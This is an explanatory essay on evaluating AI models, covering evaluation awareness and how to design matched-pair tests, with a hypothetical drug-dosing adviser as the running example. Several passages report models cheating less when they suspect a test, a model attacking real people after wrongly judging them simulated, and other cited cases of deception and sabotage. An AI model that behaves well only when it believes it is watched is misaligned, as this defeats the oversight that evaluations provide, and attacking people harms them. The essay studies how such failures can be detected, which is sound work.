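In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) obtained a more favourable result from training aimed directly at tests. They had AI agents design short training runs to improve a model's scores on public safety benchmarks for ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also improved behaviour on a benchmark the agents had not used and in audits with several rounds of conversation, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

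Part of the difference may come from how similar the test was to the training. Each method had to improve several benchmarks at once, which makes it harder to succeed by exploiting the peculiarities of any one of them, and the held-out benchmark measured the same kind of failure as the others. Training against deception can reduce deception in a new test without making the model less likely to sabotage research. Even so, the result is evidence against the general claim that training on a test's subject improves only the test score.

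*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that training on documents helps. Two models were trained on documents describing different sets of intended values, then given identical alignment training, and they ended up with different values. Kutasov helped supervise this study, so it isn't an independent replication. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other organisations, with different base models and training systems, may get different results.

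### A model that suspects a test

A language model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, described its recent findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's news report on the findings, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

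Suppose a model suspects a test in a share a of the test runs. It misbehaves at rate x when it suspects one and at rate y when it doesn't. The tester then observes

measured rate = ax + (1 − a)y

Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of test tasks, never misbehaves when it does, and misbehaves 25% of the time when it doesn't. Its measured rate of misbehavior is only 1%. If the same model suspected a test in just 10% of real tasks, it would misbehave in 22.5% of them. These rates are invented, and a model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is or act on the idea. If a model misbehaves equally often whether or not it suspects a test, its suspicion doesn't affect the measured rate. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this evaluation invariance and argues that Anthropic has published too little about how far Mythos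 5.2 has it.

Anthropic looked inside the model for signs that suspicion had affected its choices. It found them in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts and 36% of Claude Opus 5.5's, according to cheema. An AI judge made these assessments, and the percentages don't show whether the choices became better or worse.

In an outside experiment that measured such an effect directly, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, chosen because earlier work suggested that the line would be revealing, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in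 general.

Researchers can also intervene inside the network to try to change a model's suspicion that it is being tested. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that removing this suspicion increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Anthropic took a similar approach with Sonnet 4.5 after the model's measured rate of misalignment unexpectedly fell to 0%. Besides a better disposition, that score could be explained by the model's suspicion that it was being tested or by its training on test-like dilemmas.

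If a model doesn't mention a test, that is weak evidence that it doesn't suspect one. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*.

Suspecting a simulation can also make a model behave worse. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation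 is simulated.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in this kind of test, but that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether the cause is better training or greater awareness of the test.

### How far the comparison with genomic models holds

Training a model on dilemmas like those in the test resembles fine-tuning Enformer on personal genomes, which improved predictions for genes seen in training but not for new ones. In both cases, scores rose on new examples similar to the training data, and only testing on a different kind of case showed that little had carried over.

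Adding reporter data to Enformer's training did not help it with new genes, but adding a small amount of ethical advice to Claude's training improved its behaviour in dilemmas where it had to act. This is likely because a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about ethics. The new training may only have to make it apply what it has learned, whereas Enformer may never have learned the rules it needs for new genes.

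The larger difference is that nobody can measure the correct strength of a disposition. A geneticist can edit a letter of DNA, find that a gene's expression falls by 20%, and check whether a model predicted the right direction and size. In alignment tests, the rate of blackmail depends on which scenarios the testers write, and for subtler actions someone has to judge whether they count as misbehaviour. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent runs, its true failure rate in such runs is probably below about 0.3%, but that limit doesn't apply to scenarios unlike those tested.

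Nor can Enformer behave differently because it suspects a test, since a DNA sequence looks the same in a benchmark as in a clinic.

The comparison works best for changes that should have no effect. A model has no good reason to sabotage research more often because the AI in a story was renamed, or to cheat less because it was told that a task belongs to a benchmark. Any change in its behavior is therefore an error that a tester can measure. For Fable 5.2 on peralice's task, the change was 27 percentage points.

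## How to design evaluations that expose the failure

A test can reveal that a model relies on a shortcut only if it includes cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Many benchmark papers give little evidence that their tests do. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 conference papers that introduced language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence of construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability in question. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

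About 39% of the benchmarks took some or all of their questions from readily available data, which can hide a model's weaknesses. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict how well a model will handle larger numbers.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) proposes a statistical check of whether results on benchmarks of the same ability, such as mathematical reasoning, agree more closely with one another than with results on benchmarks of other abilities. But results on benchmarks that reward the same shortcut would also agree closely, so testers still need cases where the shortcut fails.

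Seven steps can help find such cases. To illustrate them, suppose a hospital is considering a language model that advises doctors on prescribing. The model's results are also hypothetical.

### 1. Split the score

The hospital starts with records of patients on 20 drugs and compares the adviser's risk estimates with what happened to the patients. A high correlation could come entirely from knowing which drugs are dangerous. As with genes and people, the variation in the outcome y splits exactly into a part between drugs and a part between patients on the same drug:

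Σ(y − ȳ)² = Σ(ȳ_d − ȳ)² + Σ(y − ȳ_d)²

Here ȳ is the overall average, ȳ_d is the average for the patient's drug, and each sum runs over all patients. A doctor who has already chosen a drug needs to know the second part. The hospital should therefore calculate a separate correlation for each drug and average the results. Bjerregaard and colleagues do the same with genes, so that a gene with thousands of tested mutations doesn't dominate the score.

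Testers can also separate how much a language model's performance varies between questions from how inconsistently it answers the same question when asked repeatedly. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes such an analysis of 22 models. The models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. They answered each table question more consistently than each fallacy question, but their performance varied more between table questions.

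An average over many kinds of task can hide as much as an average over drugs. *GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, 2026) compared 40 genomic models on 100 tasks. Enformer ranked near the middle overall but was the best of the 40 at recognising enhancers and the sites where proteins bind.

Splitting the results by drug can still mislead, because patients on the same drug differ in many ways at once. People with weak kidneys tend to be older, so an adviser that had learned nothing about kidneys could rank patients by age and get a decent score within each drug.

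### 2. Score changes on matched pairs

To separate kidney function from age, the hospital needs pairs of patients who differ only in kidney function. Linguists have long used pairs of words that differ in one sound to show that the sound affects meaning. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to ten language datasets. Experts made small edits to existing test questions, usually to change the right answer. A question and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model is consistent on the set only if it gets all of them right.

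One of the datasets tests whether a program can work out the structure of a sentence. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the final phrase describes the talks. If that phrase is changed to "with great urgency", it describes the demanding. A parser that scored 95.7% on a standard test was consistent on only 17.3% of such sets. It apparently relied mostly on the words before "with" and hardly used the words after it. On four of the datasets, people scored only 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited questions than on the originals, so the edits had not made the questions much harder.

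The hospital can build its pairs from published prescribing rules. Under one rule, older adults should get a lower dose of the painkiller tramadol if their creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is below 30 ml per minute. The first pair is two 73-year-old men with the same back pain and medical history, but one has a clearance of 24 and the other has a clearance of 52. The hospital writes 90 such pairs, each from a different rule, and describes each patient to the adviser in a separate conversation.

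| Whose dose does the adviser lower? | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Only the patient who needs it | 45 |
| Both patients | 30 |
| Neither patient | 11 |
| Only the patient who doesn't need it | 4 |

The adviser is right for 131 of 180 patients (73%), but it gets both patients right in only half the pairs. In a third of the pairs it warns about both patients, so it responds to the drug's potential risk but not to the fact that determines whether the risk applies.

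Real models often make this mistake. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 language models, all older than the current leading ones. Average accuracy was 63.6% on questions about a single fixed patient and 45.1% on sets of questions in which a changed fact decides whether a rule applies. The models got both patients right in only 20.0% of 89 linked pairs, and the best model did so in 48.3%. They correctly applied a warning 57.7% of the time but correctly withdrew one only 37.1%.

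When the models wrongly kept a warning, 85.6% of their explanations mentioned the changed fact, so most of these errors did not come from overlooking it. Lingshu-32B, for example, correctly concluded that a man with a clearance of 52 needed no dose reduction, but then cited a general concern about tramadol and weak kidneys and gave the wrong answer.

Yes-or-no advice can hide weaker leanings, so the hospital also has the adviser rate from 0 to 100 how strongly it recommends a lower dose. Direction accuracy is the share of pairs for which

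sign(f(x′) − f(x)) = sign(y′ − y)

where x and x′ are the two patients, f is the adviser's rating, and y is 1 for a patient who needs the reduction and 0 for one who doesn't. If a coin toss settles ties, an adviser that ignores the changed fact will score 50% on average. Suppose this one ranks 68 of the 90 pairs correctly, or 76%. These include all 45 pairs in the first row of the table, but only 23 of the 41 in which it gave both patients the same advice. On those 41 it does little better than tossing a coin.

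Other edits should leave the answer alone. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes a test that adds one phrase to an emergency case, such as a need for an interpreter or a lack of insurance, without changing the symptoms. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) reports that models become less accurate when patients describe the same illness in their own words. A model's answers also vary when nothing changes, so testers should subtract that variation:

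excess change = share of answers that change after the edit − share that change when the model answers the same question twice

A small test can miss a real effect, so a small excess does not prove that the edit has no effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore sets in advance the smallest difference that would matter, then tests whether the true difference is smaller.

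Matched pairs can mislead when an edit changes more than the tester intended. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) took 40 medical questions and replaced each picture with one that made a different answer correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. The model may have relied on a memorised link between picture and answer, but Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new pictures may also have been harder to read. In the interpreter test, the original case has no added phrase, so a neutral phrase of similar length would make a fairer comparison.

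Well-made pairs can reveal a failure, but Gardner and colleagues point out that a model that passes them all may still not have learned the right rule, because nobody can write every possible edit.

### How many pairs?

The hospital wants enough pairs to detect an adviser that gets 65% of directions right, when an adviser with no information would get 50%. It sets two conditions. An adviser with no information should appear different from chance in only 5% of evaluations, counting errors on both sides, and an adviser with a true accuracy of 65% should pass in 80% of them. The second figure is the test's power. The standard approximation is

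n = [(1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₀ is 0.50, p₁ is 0.65, and the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution for a two-sided 5% level and 80% power. This gives

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.477) / 0.15]² = (1.381 / 0.15)² ≈ 85

The formula treats a count as if it varied smoothly. In an exact test with 85 pairs, 52 correct directions fall just short of significance (p = 0.0503), so the adviser needs 53 and the power is only about 74%. With 90 pairs, the adviser needs 55 and the power is about 81%. Smaller advantages take far more pairs, about 783 to distinguish 55% from chance.

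These calculations assume that each pair provides independent evidence. If the hospital wrote five pairs from every rule, an adviser that misunderstood a rule would probably get several of its pairs wrong. The required number then grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of pairs per rule and ρ is the correlation between results for pairs from the same rule. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.3 the factor is 2.2, so 90 pairs become 198.

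*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports that on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was three times larger after accounting for questions that share a passage than when every question was treated as independent. Reducing it to the smaller figure would take about nine times as much data.

In one of Miller's examples, asking each question six times reduces the variance of the score by 5/9, but repeats can never reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest of the variance comes from the choice of questions.

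When comparing two models, testers should use the same pairs for both and analyse the difference on each pair, since some pairs are easy for both models and others are hard for both. *evalci* (2026) describes a free program that calculates how many test items such a comparison needs. The program also corrects for the number of comparisons, because comparing enough models will produce a "significant" difference by chance.

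A medical adviser needs to do much better than chance. This model got 68 of 90 directions right, which gives a 95% interval for its true accuracy of about 66% to 83%. It has clearly learned something, but it makes too many mistakes to be used alone.

### 3. Add baselines and a ceiling

A score means little until testers know what a model could achieve without the ability in question. One way to find out is to remove the key input. Gu and colleagues chose 175 medical questions that, according to clinicians, nobody could answer without the accompanying picture. GPT-5 answered 66.3% of them correctly with the picture and 37.7% without it, while guessing among five options would give 20%. The share of its above-chance accuracy that survived was

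(37.7 − 20) / (66.3 − 20) = 38%

The size of the drop also depends on the benchmark. Without the images, GPT-5 lost 13 points across all the questions from one medical journal but less than 4 on questions from another. A high score on the second set is therefore weak evidence that a model can read medical images.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) extended this test to six benchmarks of image and video understanding. Four leading models of late 2025 kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy when they received no images. This figure includes lucky guesses. On a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 70% with images would keep 71% of its accuracy by guessing at random. The team also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays without the X-rays. On new questions, it outperformed all the leading models, even though they could see the images,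 and outperformed radiologists by more than 10% on average.

The way testers remove the input also affects the score. GPT-5.1 did worse when Asadi and colleagues told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without comment. Testers who only ask the model to guess will underestimate how much it can get from the text. In the test by Gu and colleagues, GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without pictures because it often refused to answer. Refusing was the right response, so testers should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

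Asadi and colleagues suggest deleting every question that any of the compared models can answer without the image. On a microscopy benchmark, this left 240 of 1,042 questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. But if three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of questions (1 − 0.8³), so the procedure also deletes many good questions. In a disproportionate share of the remaining questions, the text points to a wrong answer, which may explain why GPT-5.1 fell below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating these scores as absolute.

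Matched pairs have this control built in, because without the clearance values the two men with back pain are identical and no adviser could do better than chance. But a crude rule might still do well. Suppose the hospital tries the rule "lower the dose for whichever patient has the more abnormal test result or condition", and it gets 80 of the 90 pairs right. The rule beats the adviser but uses no knowledge of drugs, so the hospital has to add pairs in which the abnormal result has no bearing on the drug, or in which both clearance values are above the threshold.

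Kathail and colleagues describe a similar precaution in genetics. Most variants that cause serious disease are rare, so a model could identify them by their rarity. Testers can prevent this by comparing them with harmless variants that are equally rare.

The ceiling comes from repeated measurement. If two doctors judge the direction for each pair and each is right with probability a, with independent errors, they will agree with probability

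a² + (1 − a)²

If the doctors agree on 82% of pairs, a is 0.9. A perfect adviser would then match one doctor's judgements only 90% of the time. This estimate is too high if the doctors share a mistaken belief, because they will agree on wrong answers.

Testers should also check the score itself, as researchers did when they calibrated metrics for gene-perturbation models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* tests its method on two samples from the same model, where the method should find no difference, and on changes with known effects, which it should detect.

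### 4. Hold out whole mechanisms

If the hospital fine-tunes the adviser on tramadol and kidney function, it should leave an entire mechanism out of the fine-tuning data, such as every rule about drug interactions, and test on that. If it tested only on new patients who take tramadol, the adviser could pass by learning the number 30. Researchers ran the equivalent test with personal genomes when they moved from new people to new genes, and most of the improvement disappeared.

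A useful measure is the share of the improvement that carries over:

transfer = gain on the held-out mechanism / gain on the mechanisms in training

If fine-tuning raises direction accuracy by 20 points on kidney rules and by 2 points on interaction rules, the transfer is 10%.

Outside testers can't control what a frontier model was trained on, and its training data probably included the prescribing guidelines. They can instead invent a drug and state its rule in the prompt: "Halve the dose of velatrine if the patient's clearance is below 40, unless the patient is on dialysis." Because this rule wasn't in the training data, the model must apply the condition as written. The testers can then change the threshold or remove the exception.

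A model may score low on a held-out mechanism only because it hasn't learned a relevant fact. The adviser can't deduce the threshold for a drug it wasn't trained on. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such background knowledge separately. The hospital could first ask the adviser to state each rule, then look at its pairs only for the rules it stated correctly.

Mechanisms can also overlap. Drugs that need a lower dose in kidney disease often need one in old age too, partly because kidneys weaken with age. Success on held-out kidney rules may then come from what the adviser learned about age.

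### 5. Compare copies and different models

When two models give opposite directions for the same pair, one of them must be wrong. If D is the share of pairs on which they disagree, then

average error rate of the two models ≥ D / 2

This holds even if nobody knows the right answers, which makes it a cheap first check on new questions.

Suppose the hospital fine-tunes a second copy of the adviser with a different random seed. Both copies get 68 of the 90 pairs right, but they disagree on 18. Even without labels, the hospital would know from these disagreements that the copies are wrong on at least 10% of pairs on average. With labels, it can also count the errors they share. Each copy makes 22 errors, for a total of 44. The disagreements account for 18 of these, so the other 26 must come from 13 pairs that both copies get wrong. If their errors were independent, they would share only about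 5. The hospital should examine the 13 shared errors for a common shortcut, such as treating every patient with a kidney diagnosis alike.

Shared errors don't prove there is a shortcut, since some pairs are harder than others and some labels may be wrong. Agreement doesn't prove correctness either, as the five copies of Basenji2 showed.

Most outsiders can't retrain a frontier model, but they can compare models from several developers, or successive versions from one. These models may have learned the same errors from the same websites. Testers should also repeat each question several times on each model before they record a disagreement, because a model that answers at random will give varying answers to the same question.

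### 6. Teach a small new task

A model that has learned a mechanism should need only a few examples to learn a new task that depends on it. Researchers used the inductive bias probe to apply this idea to simulated planets and board games, where they knew the true state. With a medical model, researchers can choose a state themselves, such as whether the patient's clearance is below the threshold for the drug.

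The hospital could label 50 cases "blue" if the clearance is below the drug's threshold and "green" otherwise, and train the adviser on them without explaining the labels. It would then test the adviser on other drugs with different thresholds. For comparison, it would train a second copy to label cases by a surface feature, such as whether the clearance is an even number or whether the case mentions the word "kidney". If the adviser learns the surface task easily but fails the first task on new drugs, it probably doesn't organise cases by whether the rule applies.

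Low scores are hard to interpret when models have few training examples. Ledneva and colleagues scored 40 genomic models on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.488 with all the training data, 0.253 with ten examples and 0.106 with one. With a single example, the models kept 38.8% of their full-data score at recognising promoters but only about 7% at predicting DNA methylation. They suggest that promoters are easier because models can recognise them from their overall mix of DNA letters. Learning from few examples may therefore depend on a shortcut, so the control task should be solvable by the same shortcut.

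A test may also miss something a model has learned because of how the input is presented. Bjerregaard and colleagues hid one DNA letter at a time and had NTv3 predict it. The model's average loss was 2.199 bits, worse than the 2 bits it would get by giving all four letters equal probability. When they also hid 12% of the surrounding letters, the loss fell to 1.375, the lowest of any model they tested. NTv3 had trained on sequences with many letters hidden, so the second test was closer to its training. Testers should try more than one way of presenting the input before concluding that a model lacks a mechanism.

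### 7. Let the model choose the change

In the first six steps, testers choose the edits and may overlook the ones that would expose a mistake. They can also have the model choose a change that should produce a given result, then find out whether it does. The natural score is the loss from following the model's choice:

regret = result of the best available change − result of the model's choice

Bjerregaard and colleagues used a version of this test on mutations whose effects a laboratory had already measured. Given one mutation, the model had to choose another with the same effect from almost 600 candidates. The researchers ranked the candidates by how closely their measured effects matched that of the given mutation, from 0 for the best to 100 for the worst. AlphaGenome's first choice had an average rank of 24.3, compared with an expected 50 for random choice and 11.8 for choosing by repeat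 measurements.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a medical evaluation in which the model must make the smallest realistic change to a case so that a different answer becomes correct, then answer the new question. In a question about the first dose of heparin, a blood thinner, one valid change was to increase the patient's weight from 50 kg to 100 kg. In another case, the model changed the patient from a man to a woman, which was realistic but didn't change its answer.

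The hospital could ask its adviser for the smallest change that would let the man with a clearance of 24 take the usual dose of tramadol. A good answer would be to raise his clearance to 35, not to make his back pain milder.

The main danger is that a model can be consistently wrong. Suppose the adviser wrongly uses 60 as the threshold. It raises the man's clearance to 65, then recommends no reduction for the new patient. Its two answers agree, so it passes any consistency test, even though a much smaller change would have been enough. The hospital has to check the choice against the published rule, or measurements where it can get them.

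A model may also tend to choose changes whose effects are obvious. Testers should therefore mix its choices with randomly picked ones and have it predict every result before they reveal any.

### Objections

The work needed to build effect-level tests varies by field. Most of the experts who wrote contrast sets needed one to three minutes per edited question, though questions about sentence structure took about 15. At those rates, 90 edits would take between 1.5 and 22.5 hours. Medical questions take more work because specialists have to check them. Hou and colleagues kept that work manageable by turning each guideline into a structured rule, generating questions from it with a program, and having experts review the results. The work is a more serious obstacle in genetics, because someone has to make the edit in a cell and measure what happens. However, existing measurements, such as those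 Bjerregaard and colleagues used, can be used for most of the steps.

Leaked questions are a problem for any public test. Asadi and colleagues found that just naming a benchmark in the prompt raised models' accuracy. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions secret and adding a distinctive marker string to the public ones so developers can find them in their training data. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which started in July 2026, goes further by running models on secret data in a closed environment. Genomics is one of its first three subjects.

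Matched pairs offer some protection against memorisation, because a model that has memorised the answer for the man with a clearance of 24 will get the wrong answer when the value becomes 52. The protection ends once both versions leak into training data, but a program can produce new pairs with different drugs and values. Awareness of being tested should also matter less here than in alignment tests, because both cases in a pair look equally artificial.

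Edits can produce patients who could not exist. If an edit makes an 80-year-old pregnant, a model that ignores the pregnancy may be responding sensibly to an obvious error. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) raises a similar question by testing models on altered medical evidence, in some cases with an instruction to be sceptical. A model that sticks to what it learned in training may be failing to use the evidence or correctly discounting it. Testers can reduce this problem by using only values that occur in real patients and having specialists judge whether each edited case is plausible. An edit can be as small as one in *MedEinst* (2026), where two paired cases have the same symptoms and a single item in the patient's history changes from a collapsed lung to a blood clot in a deep vein.

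The correct direction may also be uncertain, because guidelines are expert judgements and a patient with a clearance of 31 is hardly safer than one with 29. The hospital should therefore choose values well away from the threshold. Hou and colleagues' reviewers initially agreed 85.3% of the time on whether a question was valid, and the team dropped the questions that stayed in dispute.

Some wrong labels will remain, but testers can allow for them. If a share e of the labels is wrong at random, a model with a true direction accuracy of a will appear to score

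a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, a perfect model scores 90%, and one with a true accuracy of 65% scores 62%. The hospital would then need about 134 pairs instead of 85 to distinguish the second model from chance. Random label errors therefore make a test weaker, but they can't make a model with no information look good. Systematic errors can, if the model has learned to make the same mistakes as the people who wrote the labels.

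The most fundamental objection is that causes don't matter as long as conditions stay the same, which is often true. A hospital predicting how many beds it will need next week can use any reliable pattern, just as a forecaster can use a barometer. For such uses, a model should be tested on new cases from the same source, and it shouldn't lose points for lacking a mechanism that nobody needs.

But conditions can change without warning, as they did when the pneumonia detector received scans from new hospitals. Some uses of a model also change the conditions. If doctors stop prescribing a drug because patients who take it have high risk scores, the pattern behind the scores may disappear. A doctor who lowers a dose because of the adviser's rating is intervening, and needs to know how the lower dose will affect this patient. Accuracy on past patients can't establish that, because other doctors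 chose those patients' doses for their own reasons.
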